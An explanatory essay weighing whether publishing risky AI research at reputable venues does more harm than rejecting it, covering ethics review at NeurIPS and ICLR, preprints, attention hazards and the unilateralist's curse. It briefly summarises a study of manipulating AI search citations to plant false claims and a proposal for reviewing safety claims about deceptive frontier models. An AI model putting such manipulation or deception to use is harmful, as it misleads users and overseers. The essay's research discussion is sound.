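# Whether publishing risky AI research in reputable venues does more harm than leaving it unpublished

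## The question and how AI research reaches its readers

Publication norms are the rules and habits by which researchers, their employers, journals and conferences decide which results to make public and in what form. In artificial intelligence (AI), these norms drew organised attention around 2019 and 2020, when several institutions began asking how to handle results that might cause harm if released. One example is a method for making realistic fake video. Another is a claim that software can recognise criminals by their faces, which is probably false and could cause harm if somebody acted on it.

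Suppose researchers send a result like that to a reputable venue, a journal or conference whose acceptance is widely seen as a sign of quality, such as *Nature*, *Science* or one of the largest AI conferences. Acceptance gives the paper reach, because more people find it. It also gives the paper endorsement, the authority of having passed peer review, whatever the paper's content. Both can make a harmful result more harmful. But if the venue refuses the paper, the result may go unnoticed, so that nobody prepares for it, or it may circulate anyway among people who never see a competent criticism of it. It is therefore not obvious whether publication does more harm than refusal.

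This version of the question comes from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). The institute, a non-profit research group, drew on two workshops it held on 13 and 20 May 2020 with the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. It argued mostly for stricter norms, such as expert panels to judge risk and a record of papers that venues reject as too risky. Among the possible drawbacks, under the heading "Misplaced accountability", it asked whether risky research is more dangerous underground or when "publicized and sanctioned by highly regarded institutions and publications". It leaned towards the view that endorsement does more damage. The institute also warned of a "black market" in rejected research, but thought this danger too small to count against stricter rules. It argued mostly from examples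 and did not measure either effect.

Researchers were already open to some kind of check on publication. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences. Most favoured sharing every aspect of research openly, yet 59% also supported review before publication for work with "some chance of adverse impact". While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Only 17% of those invited responded, and the survey left out people whose work the conferences had always rejected.

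### From preprint to verdict

AI conferences have much of the prestige that journals have in other sciences. The three that matter most here are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

AI papers often reach readers before peer review. Researchers post them online as preprints, usually on arXiv, a free server that has operated since 1991 and also serves physics, mathematics and other fields. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not referee it. A researcher who has second thoughts after posting a dangerous result usually cannot have it removed, because arXiv considers removal requests only where the submitter had no legal right to grant the licence.

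The authors also submit the paper to a conference, before or after posting the preprint. ICLR forbids sending the same work to two venues at once, but it does not count a copy on arXiv as prior publication. Under ICLR's 2027 rules, such a copy does not break the anonymity of the review either, although a reviewer who searches for the title may well find the authors' names. Several reviewers score the paper, and the authors reply. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, weighs the reviews and replies, and the program chairs who run the selection make the final decision.

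ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews of them. The chairs rejected 779 papers without a full review for breaking procedural or content rules, and authors withdrew 5,042. Of the 13,763 papers that got a decision, 5,355 were accepted and 8,408 were rejected. (These groups add up to 59 more than the stated total, and the organisers don't explain why.) The official acceptance rate of 27.4% is a share of all valid submissions; among papers that got a decision, the rate was about 39%. Reviewers wrote about four reviews each, so it is unlikely that a panel of specialists considered the social consequences of each paper.

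Rejected authors can usually submit their papers elsewhere. The ICLR organisers told them they hoped the reviews would help with "future publication", and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute complained in 2020 about authors who make quick, minor changes and try other conferences until one accepts the paper. Venues differ in how much of a rejected paper's record they make public. ICLR releases every submission with its reviews once decisions are out, whereas NeurIPS and ICML release a rejected paper only if its authors opt in. In 2021 NeurIPS gave authors two weeks to do so. Its organisers chose the private default to spare junior researchers public criticism, and accepted that it would do less to discourage premature submissions.

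Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026) announced the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap while staff improve their moderation tools. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, partly because of AI tools. The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Submissions reached another record in October, at 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap is not based on a paper's risk, and it does not stop anyone from posting a single dangerous paper.

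### Ethics review and its record

Peer reviewers traditionally ask whether a paper is correct, new and interesting. In 2020 NeurIPS also began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, good and bad, and let reviewers raise an ethics flag, a formal request to check the submission for ethical problems. ICLR likewise asks its reviewers to report possible breaches of its code of ethics.

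*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how ethics review worked in its second year. A technical reviewer or area chair who saw an ethical problem ticked a box and chose a category. An algorithm then assigned the paper to two ethics reviewers from a pool of 105, many of them from outside machine learning. They joined the discussion of the paper and usually asked for modest changes, such as a franker account of its limitations. Sometimes they asked for new experiments, a different dataset, or restrictions on who could get the data or code. In serious cases, the chairs made acceptance conditional on such changes or rejected the paper.

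NeurIPS (2026) keeps ethics flags confidential during review. If a flagged paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish its ethics reviews, so readers may not know that anyone raised a concern.

Outright rejections on ethical grounds have been rare. In 2020, thirteen papers had strong technical reviews and an ethics flag, according to the organisers' own account, which Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) reprinted. Four were rejected because of ethical considerations and seven were conditionally accepted. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported four rejections. In 2021, reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which eventually got in. They rejected one from the main track because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time, and a separate datasets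 track rejected another partly for ethical reasons.

In 2020 the ethics reviewers saw only papers that had already impressed the technical reviewers, while in 2021 they saw every flagged paper, so the difference between the two years is not good evidence of a sudden softening. The organisers did, however, say that they meant the process to educate authors, not to police them. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) took the same view in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. That year the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four dataset papers, but left the final decision to the chairs of the dataset track.

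Flags are much more common. NeurIPS (2023) reported 502 flagged submissions, or 3.77% of the total. For the year before, it reported 362 flagged papers in the main track, whereas Luccioni and colleagues had reported 419. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found flags on 107 ICLR submissions in 2022 and on 1,100 in 2026. Part of that increase must reflect the conference's growth, and 1,100 is still under 6% of the 2026 submissions. Nishi and colleagues also found that flags seldom change the research afterwards.

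A flag is an unreliable sign that a paper is dangerous. Of the 419 papers in the 2022 count, 103 turned out to have no apparent ethical issue. In 2021, some reviewers flagged papers because they found the results poorly presented. Reviewers also missed work on surveillance and face generation, which the chairs tried to catch with keyword searches late in the process. That year NeurIPS also sent 882 papers to two independent committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but both flagged the same paper in only three cases. Specialists did only somewhat better. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it had an ethical problem.

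The question is narrower in practice, because the NeurIPS organisers have reported only a handful of cases in which a sound, interesting paper was rejected purely because it was dangerous. Many more risky papers must be among the thousands rejected because reviewers find them unconvincing or dull. In 2021, 16% of flagged papers were accepted, against 25.6% of all submissions, but the organisers' figures cannot show how much of that gap came from ethical concerns and how much from weak research.

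### What makes a result risky

People may call a paper "risky" for quite different reasons. One is that its result is misusable, which means that it is sound and someone could use it to do harm. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a technique for making realistic fake video. The technique is dangerous because it works, and a reviewer who confirms that it works makes it, if anything, more useful to a forger.

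An unsound result is false or badly supported, and it does harm when people believe it and act on it. In June 2020 researchers pressed the publisher Springer to withdraw a paper whose authors said they could "predict criminality" from faces with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The critics objected to racial bias and flawed methods. Nobody could use such software to find criminals, but a police force that trusted it could stop and question many innocent people. Competent review ought to help with unsound results, since reviewers are supposed to find bad evidence.

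Some papers are hard to sort this way. One research team said its software could tell people's sexual orientation from photographs, and leading AI researchers disputed the work in detail, which would make the result unsound if they were right. But software that worked as the team said could be misused, most obviously by a government that persecutes gay people. An editor may have to decide on such a paper before anyone has settled whether the result is sound.

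Ethics reviewers also deal with research that wronged people in the way it was done, whatever its findings. Bengio and colleagues list projects that collected information about individuals without regard for consent, appeared to exploit the workers who labelled the data, or kept using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Much of this harm happens before submission, so refusing the paper cannot undo it, but refusal may deter other teams and keep an improper dataset from spreading further. The case for refusing such work rests on deterrence and fairness to the people involved, and evidence about readers and misusers has little bearing on it.

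The published counts combine these problems. In 2021 NeurIPS reviewers marked 52 papers for inappropriate applications or impact, the category closest to misuse. They marked 51 for privacy and security, 47 for research integrity issues such as plagiarism, and 22 for inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms, with some papers in more than one category. So the 1,100 flags at ICLR in 2026 are not an estimate of how many dangerous results passed through the conference.

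### Three ways of being unpublished

"Unpublished" is equally ambiguous. Anyone can read a rejected paper that is available as a preprint. The preprint lacks the venue's endorsement and perhaps some reach, but it includes the method, the claims and often the code. If the result can be misused, the preprint may do nearly as much harm as publication would. If the result is unsound, the lack of endorsement could reduce the harm considerably, provided that readers notice it.

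Other rejected work never reaches the public. This happens when authors post no preprint, are rejected by NeurIPS or ICML, and then keep the paper private instead of trying again. ICLR leaves rejected papers online with the reviewers' objections. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute seems to have had unseen work in mind when it wrote that a rejected submission would probably get minimal attention. Yet it also observed that popular media had covered dubious research from preprint servers, which fits badly with the idea that rejected work goes unnoticed.

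Withheld work is research that its authors or their employer chose never to release, not research that a venue rejected. Outsiders generally cannot tell how much of it exists. The motive may be caution, but the Partnership on AI warns that a company could also claim to be acting responsibly when it is protecting its intellectual property. The Partnership's guidance also describes milder options, such as delaying a release until safeguards are ready or releasing a system in stages.

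Whether publication does more harm may depend on whether the alternative is a rejected paper that is available as a preprint or a paper that is withheld entirely. A forger can already use the preprint. A withheld paper doesn't help the forger, but it doesn't warn the people who build detectors either. The effect of withholding also depends a good deal on how soon another group finds the same thing and whether that group is as careful.

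## The case that endorsement does more harm

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's short argument mixes reach with endorsement, but its opening points are only about reach. The institute expects a rejected paper to "receive minimal attention". An accepted paper has a larger and better-placed audience, because academics turn to respected journals and conferences for the latest progress in the field, and journalists often cover the same papers.

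The institute argues that because readers know reputable venues use peer review, they assume somebody competent has checked the work, and general audiences become less likely to question it. Acceptance can therefore hide a danger, because the paper has "all the characteristics of an acceptable or even outstanding paper". The institute concludes that publishing a risky paper may do significant harm that rejection would have avoided. It thinks AI is especially exposed because the research is highly technical, attracts disproportionate attention and leads the public to overestimate what the systems can do.

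Publication can mislead readers even when reviewers are careful. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute complains elsewhere that journals usually judge work "purely on its scientific merit", so acceptance means at most that reviewers found a paper sound and interesting. A company might read about a voice-cloning method in respected proceedings and build a product on it, assuming that reviewers had considered the risk of impersonation when they had only judged the method's scientific merit.

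Reviewers also make mistakes. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges machine-learning conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques, argues that these conferences sometimes accept "and even highlight" misleading, incorrect or fraudulent research, which spreads false information. One of its examples is an optimisation paper that ICML named as outstanding in 2023. An error in that field is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the same review process handles papers on policing and medicine. However, *Position* argues that reforming peer review to keep bad work out is probably impractical, given reviewers' incentives and the trust that institutions place in the present system. If that is right, stricter refusal is a poor remedy for unsound results, because conferences can't reliably recognise them.

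### Strategic silence

The institute supports its case with the principle of "strategic silence", which it takes from *Information Disorder* (2017), a report on disinformation that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan wrote for the Council of Europe. According to this principle, harmful material needs a platform to spread, so an outlet can limit the damage by not discussing it. For example, a newspaper that prints a careful rebuttal of a rumour from a small internet forum introduces the rumour to most of its readers, who would otherwise not have seen it.

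This applies fairly well to unsound results. Like a rumour, a false claim that software can identify criminals by their faces does more harm as more people believe it.

Refusing a paper reduces its readership, but this may do little to prevent misuse, because one competent reader may be enough to do the harm. Most of the readers lost would never have misused the result, while a forger looking for a better method can search the preprints. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks how much a would-be misuser has to work with, from a bare idea through pseudocode and a detailed paper to the trained model, the source code and a finished product. Once researchers have posted their code, a conference's decision does not move the result back down that scale. Hagendorff gives the example of DeepNude, an application that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. Its developers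 withdrew it from sale soon after release, but people kept using it through other websites.

Endorsement could still help a misuser in a way the institute does not discuss. There are far more preprints than anyone could test, so someone who wants a technique that works might use acceptance at a good conference to choose which to try. This is speculation, but it is the most plausible way for endorsement, as distinct from reach, to make a sound result more dangerous.

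Silence also works only if most outlets keep it. A newspaper that ignores a rumour achieves little if its rivals print it, and AI researchers whose paper is rejected by one conference can submit it to another.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also proposes that publishers keep a public list of rejected papers, with the reasons for each rejection, because it worries that editors could suppress work by marginalised researchers and call this safety. The list would help protect against biased editors, but it would also give misusers a catalogue of the research that experts consider most dangerous.

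*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a public log that would ease this conflict. Each time researchers withheld material from their own work, a named committee would sign an entry listing the categories of material withheld, the level of disclosure and a date for reconsidering the restriction. The material itself would stay private. A conference could record its refusals in the same way, although outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether a particular refusal was fair.

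### Whether venues share responsibility

A venue that promotes a paper arguably shares responsibility for what follows. It might therefore have a reason to refuse a harmful paper even if the paper would spread just as far without its help, much as a shop can decline to stock a product that customers can buy next door.

Members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, made a related argument in 2018. In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) call it a "moral imperative" for computing researchers to address the downsides of their innovations, and they want to use the "gatekeeping functionality" of peer review to make this happen. Reviewers would require every paper and grant application to discuss its reasonably foreseeable harms as rigorously as its benefits. As a first test of what is reasonable, they suggest requiring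 authors to address any relevant harm that has had significant media coverage.

One of their hypothetical cases is a paper that predicts illness from people's behaviour on social media. Its authors praise earlier diagnosis but do not mention how tracking could affect privacy or insurance. Reviewers would reject that paper for misrepresenting its impact, but could accept a version that dealt with those harms properly.

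Hecht and colleagues then consider a paper that authors and reviewers agree will do more harm than good, even after allowing for future research and policy. They think conferences should still publish it. Instead, they want universities to count a record of antisocial research against a researcher in hiring and tenure decisions, as universities already do with plagiarism. They are stricter with grant applications, since they see no reason for taxpayers to fund work that will hurt them. The proposal therefore defends gatekeeping that requires researchers to be candid about harm.

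If the worry is that acceptance hides a paper's dangers, a venue can respond simply by requiring authors to describe those dangers in the paper. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute supports such statements but fears that they could become another "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research, giving readers a second seal of approval to trust. When results can be misused, the statements raise a different problem. Hagendorff notes that transparency about risks can give people ideas for abuse, and a thorough account of how criminals might apply a method is useful to them.

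Hecht and colleagues also describe the technology press as a "secondary gatekeeper". They want reporters to ask every researcher about downsides, and some of the group would prefer that journalists not cover preprints at all. If journalists followed that advice, rejected papers would get less attention. The strength of the Montreal argument therefore depends partly on whether journalists cover rejected papers, which conferences do not control.

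Hagendorff is more willing to keep results from the public. He gives two replies to the objection that if one team holds back, another will do the work anyway. The first is that restraint encourages restraint in others, because studies find that people imitate both good and bad conduct. Those studies concern moral behaviour in general, so they are weak evidence about what a rival laboratory would do. His second and better reply is that discoveries are not inevitable, so the most one can claim is that others *might* do the work. That possibility doesn't settle whether to publish, and an editor has to ask how likely a rival discovery is and how soon it would come.

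Refusal may also discourage future work. Hagendorff points out that the researchers who learned to infer personality from people's online traces would have missed out on a great deal of reputation had they not published. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites the same incentive when it plays down the "black market" in rejected research. It argues that AI careers depend on acceptance by recognised venues, so researchers should drift towards work those venues will accept. Refusing a paper could then do some good even if the paper spreads freely. Neither source measures this effect, and venues have refused so few papers on ethical grounds that researchers have had little reason so far to change their plans.

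### Support for gatekeeping since 2025

Recent defenders of a stronger role for conferences mostly want them to attach conditions to publication. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) objects that the major AI conferences do not systematically assess dual-use risks, meaning the risks that useful results will be put to harmful uses. It proposes a form on which authors would list foreseeable military applications and the uses they object to. Conferences would display these conditions with the paper in a machine-readable format and encourage the view that it is unethical to build on research in breach of its conditions. The paper calls this "lighter-touch governance", which seems fair, since an army could ignore the conditions and use the method anyway.

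The complaint that venues do not systematically check papers for danger is right, although reviewers can sometimes raise concerns. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a study of reviewing at ICML 2026, reproduces a review form that let reviewers flag a paper and ask for an expert in "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact". The flag was optional, so the conference found out about a danger only if a reviewer noticed it and chose to report it.

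If an AI company wrongly reports that one of its most advanced models falls below some threshold of danger, acceptance at a top conference could reassure the people who ought to be worried. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that authors list each safety claim about such models and place the evidence for it in one of three tiers, according to how much of it they can share. Reviewers would examine sensitive material in confidence, and a panel of five to seven people would have to do so if it touched on matters such as cyberattacks, deception by models, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the authors could not share the evidence even in confidence, the claim could stay in the paper but would lose "the right to function as a strong scientific warrant".

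Under that rule, the paper appears and anyone can read its claim, but the conference declines to vouch for it. This addresses much of the Montreal concern about unsound results without suppressing the paper, provided that readers notice which claims the conference has vouched for. It would not prevent a criminal from copying a sound method.

Evidence on what ordinary researchers think is older. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 373 people answered a question about whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review. Of these, 20% strongly agreed, 39% somewhat agreed, 19% somewhat disagreed and 14% strongly disagreed. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to prioritise it more.

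The question described something milder than a venue refusing a paper. It covered firms, governments and universities, and defined review as a discussion of at least an hour that included the lead and senior authors and could lead to real decisions, such as leaving out parts of the research. A researcher could welcome that conversation among colleagues and still object to an anonymous committee rejecting the paper. The survey also came before NeurIPS began its ethics reviews in 2020, so respondents had not seen that system at work. One result hints that they might have accepted a role for conference organisers. When asked whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest, they gave some of their highest ratings to non-governmental scientific organisations, and the example in the question was AAAI, which runs a large AI conference. But respondents could trust such an association in general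 without wanting it to reject sound papers.

### The argument against its own examples

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that popular media have often covered dubious research from "low-quality journals, preprint servers, and other places", and that this has significantly affected how the public sees AI. None of that coverage required a reputable venue. Most rejected papers may still get little attention, since conferences reject thousands a year and journalists write about very few. But journalists look for startling claims, and a program that reads criminality from faces is a better story than a slightly faster way to train a neural network. The papers that worry the institute most are therefore probably the least likely to stay obscure after rejection. It would be more defensible to claim that acceptance adds to the attention a paper would have attracted anyway, though the institute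 has no figures on how much.

The institute's claim that publication "essentially shields the paper from any scrutiny" has a similar problem. The institute itself says that leading AI researchers "thoroughly debunked" its main example, the study that claimed to detect sexual orientation from photographs, although Hagendorff cites a replication that confirmed the findings. It also describes how a "highly revered" journal accepted work the institute likens to phrenology, faced a severe backlash from scholars, and ended up with a retraction and an apology. And when researchers campaigned against the paper on predicting criminality, they pressured its publisher, Springer. A well-known venue gives critics a target, and it may well have brought these papers more expert scrutiny than they would have had on an obscure website.

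The claim is more convincing if it applies only to people outside the field. The study of sexual orientation kept receiving media attention despite the experts' objections, and an official choosing software for a police force could easily see the headline and miss the rebuttal. Famous controversies are also a biased sample. If a respected conference accepts a paper with a subtle error and nobody protests, the paper will not appear in a list of scandals, so the institute's examples cannot show how often acceptance makes readers less critical.

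The argument is therefore strongest when a result is unsound, the people who will act on it do not hear the criticism, and acceptance makes them trust it more than they would trust a preprint. It is much weaker when a result is sound, open to misuse, and already online with its code. The case for rejecting such a paper must then rest on discouraging similar projects in the future, or on the possibility that misusers look to what good conferences accept when deciding what to use.

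## The case that refusal does more harm, or changes little

Critics of refusal make two arguments that are hard to reconcile. They say that refusing a dangerous paper hides it from people who could correct it or prepare for it. They also say that refusal hides nothing, because the authors can post the paper themselves or submit it to another conference. Both arguments could be true of the same paper only if it reached misusers or gullible buyers while competent critics overlooked it.

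### The "black market"

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute favours strict norms but explains how they could hide research. If venues refuse a paper, researchers may publicise it in other ways, and the work then escapes "mainstream critique and necessary scrutiny". The institute also worries that secrecy could encourage people to recreate systems underground without proper controls. Hagendorff expects similar side effects from laws. He thinks compulsory registration would push some research into secrecy and export controls would create black markets.

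An unsound result that is used without being published escapes outside criticism. If a firm builds software on a refused paper that no outsider has read and sells it to the police, they will find no published rebuttal. When a result can be misused, withholding it hurts the people who would build defences. The Montreal report itself notes that cryptographers share their systems openly so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses.

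*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) uses this reasoning to defend its own publication. It measures how the choice of website and the number of posts affect what AI search tools cite, which would interest anyone who wants to plant a false claim in the tools' answers. It argues that firms already sell such manipulation, that defenders need the figures more than attackers do, and that policymakers could not otherwise judge how serious the problem is. The paper leaves out its templates for generating content. Authors are not neutral judges of their own papers, and this defence depends on attackers already having the method, so it would not justify publishing a new one.

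*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position on new and very dangerous knowledge. It warns that AI systems that do science could produce dangerous information so fast that nobody could reverse its spread, and that unconditional openness may no longer be viable for risks such as biological ones. So the black-market argument is stronger in fields where defenders can act on a warning.

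There is a little evidence on whether researchers behave worse without peer review. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) compares 35 peer-reviewed papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks with 19 that were available only as preprints. The preprints discussed ethics roughly one and a half times as often, and every paper that reported a coordinated disclosure of a vulnerability was a preprint. But 68% of the preprints released material such as code or prompts, compared with 40% of the reviewed papers. With so few papers, none of these differences is statistically significant, and some preprints may just be too new to have been reviewed. The comparison doesn't support the idea that researchers ignore ethics when their work is unreviewed, though they may release more material that could be misused.

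### Who needs a reputable venue

The Montreal institute replies that few researchers would bother to circulate refused work, because most people who can build innovative AI work for universities or companies, where it would be "of limited use" to their careers. That is plausible for a doctoral student with an ordinary paper.

The career argument is less plausible for a spectacular result, which would make a researcher's reputation without journal publication. The argument may therefore fail for the most dangerous results in particular. In *The Importance of Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo and Clifton (2019) describe asking many mathematicians what they would do if they found a fast way to factorise large numbers, which would break the RSA encryption that protects much internet commerce. A typical answer was "I would publish it on arXiv immediately." This was an informal exercise about a hypothetical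 discovery, and they do not say how many people they asked.

Publication rules may influence where company researchers work, though people change jobs for many reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind was losing more staff to rivals at the same time as it tightened its publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Researchers at Zeki, which compiled the staffing data, thought the rules might have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini also gave weight to publication policy in a 2025 career update, writing that people at Anthropic shared his philosophy on publishing security work.

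This supports the institute's reply, because it suggests that company researchers want to publish. But their employer decides whether they may, and a preprint or a post on the company's website might satisfy them as well as a conference would. If a conference rejects their paper, they are still paid, and the company can still build the result into a product.

Independent developers have less need for a venue. Hagendorff's examples from 2019 include a website by Adam King that generated text on any topic, and FakeApp, a program that let anyone make fake videos. People who build such tools want users, and a conference doesn't control whether they get them. Hagendorff also observes that ready-made software keeps lowering the skill needed for misuse, so the group that career incentives don't affect is growing.

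Career incentives are also irrelevant to hostile states. The black-market argument does not apply to them either, because their military laboratories already work in secret for reasons unrelated to conference policy. Refusal affects these states mainly by leaving them fewer finished methods to copy. But it may also keep defenders in other countries from learning what a hostile state has already worked out on its own.

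### Refusal as gatekeeping

Editors could use their power to refuse dangerous papers against inconvenient ones too. The Montreal institute imagines a publisher that has ties to an AI model's backers, suppresses researchers' finding of a risk in the model, and calls this responsible release. The institute also expects strict norms to be hardest on new researchers in countries with little AI research, who may not know the norms.

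Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) raise the same worry on a larger scale in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. Less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. They think established procedures would reduce this danger, because a laboratory could no longer use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep an advance to itself.

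The institute's example is hypothetical, and AI conferences have refused so few papers on ethical grounds that a pattern of abuse would be hard to detect. Arbitrary decisions may be a more likely problem than corrupt ones, because reviewers raise ethics flags so inconsistently that a paper's acceptance could depend on who reviewed it.

An appeal would help with both problems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes requiring a committee to state who could misuse the material and how, the harm it expects, and whether redaction or controlled access would be enough. Omitting any of these would itself be a reason not to approve the restriction. Anyone who contests the decision would get a second review, by a committee in which at least half the members had no part in the original decision. A conference could hardly do this for thousands of flagged papers, but it could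 for the few it means to refuse as too dangerous.

### Advertising the danger

Refusing to publish can also help misusers find a dangerous method. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an attention hazard as the risk created by drawing attention to potent ideas or data, even when they are already "known". Somebody who wants to do harm must search through many possible methods for a good one, and a public statement that experts consider a particular method too dangerous to print shortens that search.

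Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's "rather dull" book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

A public list of refusals carries this risk. The signed log proposed in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* should reduce it when the sensitive part is a technical detail, but would help less when the secret is that something can be done at all. Bostrom points out that showing a thing is possible can encourage others to attempt it.

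Acceptance creates an attention hazard too. A prominent talk at NeurIPS probably draws more people to a method than a rejection does, and Bostrom warns that even discussions of defence can show an enemy where the weak points are. His argument is therefore a reason to handle dangerous papers quietly, whether a venue accepts or refuses them. NeurIPS can refuse a paper quietly, but ICLR cannot, because it publishes its rejections.

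Laboratories that withhold their own work face the same difficulty. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, because people might use it maliciously. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that the researcher Zachary Lipton criticised the decision as either futile or a media strategy to create hype.

### When authors can go elsewhere

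The objection that refusal changes little applies more strongly to conferences, because they do not control the work they reject. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), an interview study of ethics at computer security and privacy conferences, reports that a common objection to rejecting papers on ethical grounds is that authors can publish elsewhere. The interviewees still tended to see the right to reject as essential, partly because it enforces the community's standards. One junior interviewee wondered whether strictness at the top conferences might have a "trickle-down effect" on less prestigious ones.

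A simple calculation shows why the objection appeals to people. If four conferences each accept 27% of submissions, about the rate at ICLR in 2026, and decide independently, the chance that at least one would accept a given paper is 1 − 0.73⁴, or about 72%.

Real decisions are correlated, because each committee reads the same paper with the same faults. A 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees shows roughly how much this matters. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If their decisions had been independent, about 40% of the papers would have been accepted by at least one committee, but the actual figure was 34%. A paper that one committee had rejected had only a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other.

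If a paper had a 22.7% chance of acceptance at its first conference and 14.9% at each of the next three, it would have about a 52% chance of getting into at least one. If the decisions were independent and the chance stayed at 22.7% each time, the total would be 64%. Even 52% is probably too high for an unchanged paper at equally selective venues, since each rejection is more evidence that reviewers dislike it.

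Authors can improve these odds by revising the paper, trying less selective venues and submitting more than four times. But a visible record of rejection may hurt their chances. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports that machine-learning researchers worry about bias against resubmitted papers. Such bias would make later decisions depend even more on earlier ones.

The averages also mix strong papers with weak ones. If a conference refuses a sound paper only because it is dangerous, its reviewers already think the work is good. In the NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other. The refused paper might therefore have nearly even odds at the next comparable conference, provided that the new committee did not also object to the danger. That committee may never consider the danger, given the lack of systematic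 checks that *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* criticises. An unsound paper rejected for weak evidence is more likely to face odds of around 15%. Refusal by a single venue therefore blocks unsound results more effectively than misusable ones, even before counting preprints.

Even if no copy of a paper circulated, another team might make the same discovery. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley's report on a 2019 role-playing exercise, suggests that withholding a paper may delay similar work by only "a few months or years". Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that such a delay can still be valuable if somebody uses it to build defences.

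Chiodo and Clifton, like Hagendorff, do not assume that a rival will do the work if one researcher refuses. They add that good mathematicians are scarce and take years to train. That was a fair point in 2019, but it becomes weaker as AI systems do more of the work.

### The least cautious decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem behind these cases. Suppose that several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, such as releasing a dangerous result. If the step is harmful, and each person independently has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The resubmission calculation has the same form, with *p* as the chance of acceptance. Because the most optimistic person can act alone, the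 chance of a mistake rises with the number of people who can act.

In one example, a step does one unit of harm, and each person's estimate of its effect has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. Someone deciding alone would wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The model assumes that everybody acts in good faith, but authors and conferences gain from publishing exciting work, so the real problem could be worse. It also assumes independent errors, but people who share the same training will make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect of adding more people.

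In one case from biology, rejection did not prevent publication. In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta built horsepox, a virus that does not cause disease in humans, from pieces of DNA, which raised the worry that the same approach would work for smallpox. Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, recounts that two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. The journal's dual-use research committee had judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, but several biosecurity experts later said the committee was wrong. Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) had predicted after the two rejections that the work would probably appear somewhere.

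Lentzos does not say why those two journals turned the paper down, so they may not have been more cautious than *PLOS One*. News of the experiment had also been public since 2017, so a refusal could have kept only the details secret. Lentzos blames a system that leaves such choices to individual researchers and so to "the judgement of the most extreme outlier".

Bostrom and colleagues still want people in this position to be cautious and allow for the likelihood that they are the optimist. In a version of their model where everyone follows the same rule, a person deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but someone in a group of four should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. By the same logic, an editor who learns that other journals refused a paper as too dangerous should distrust his or her own enthusiasm for it.

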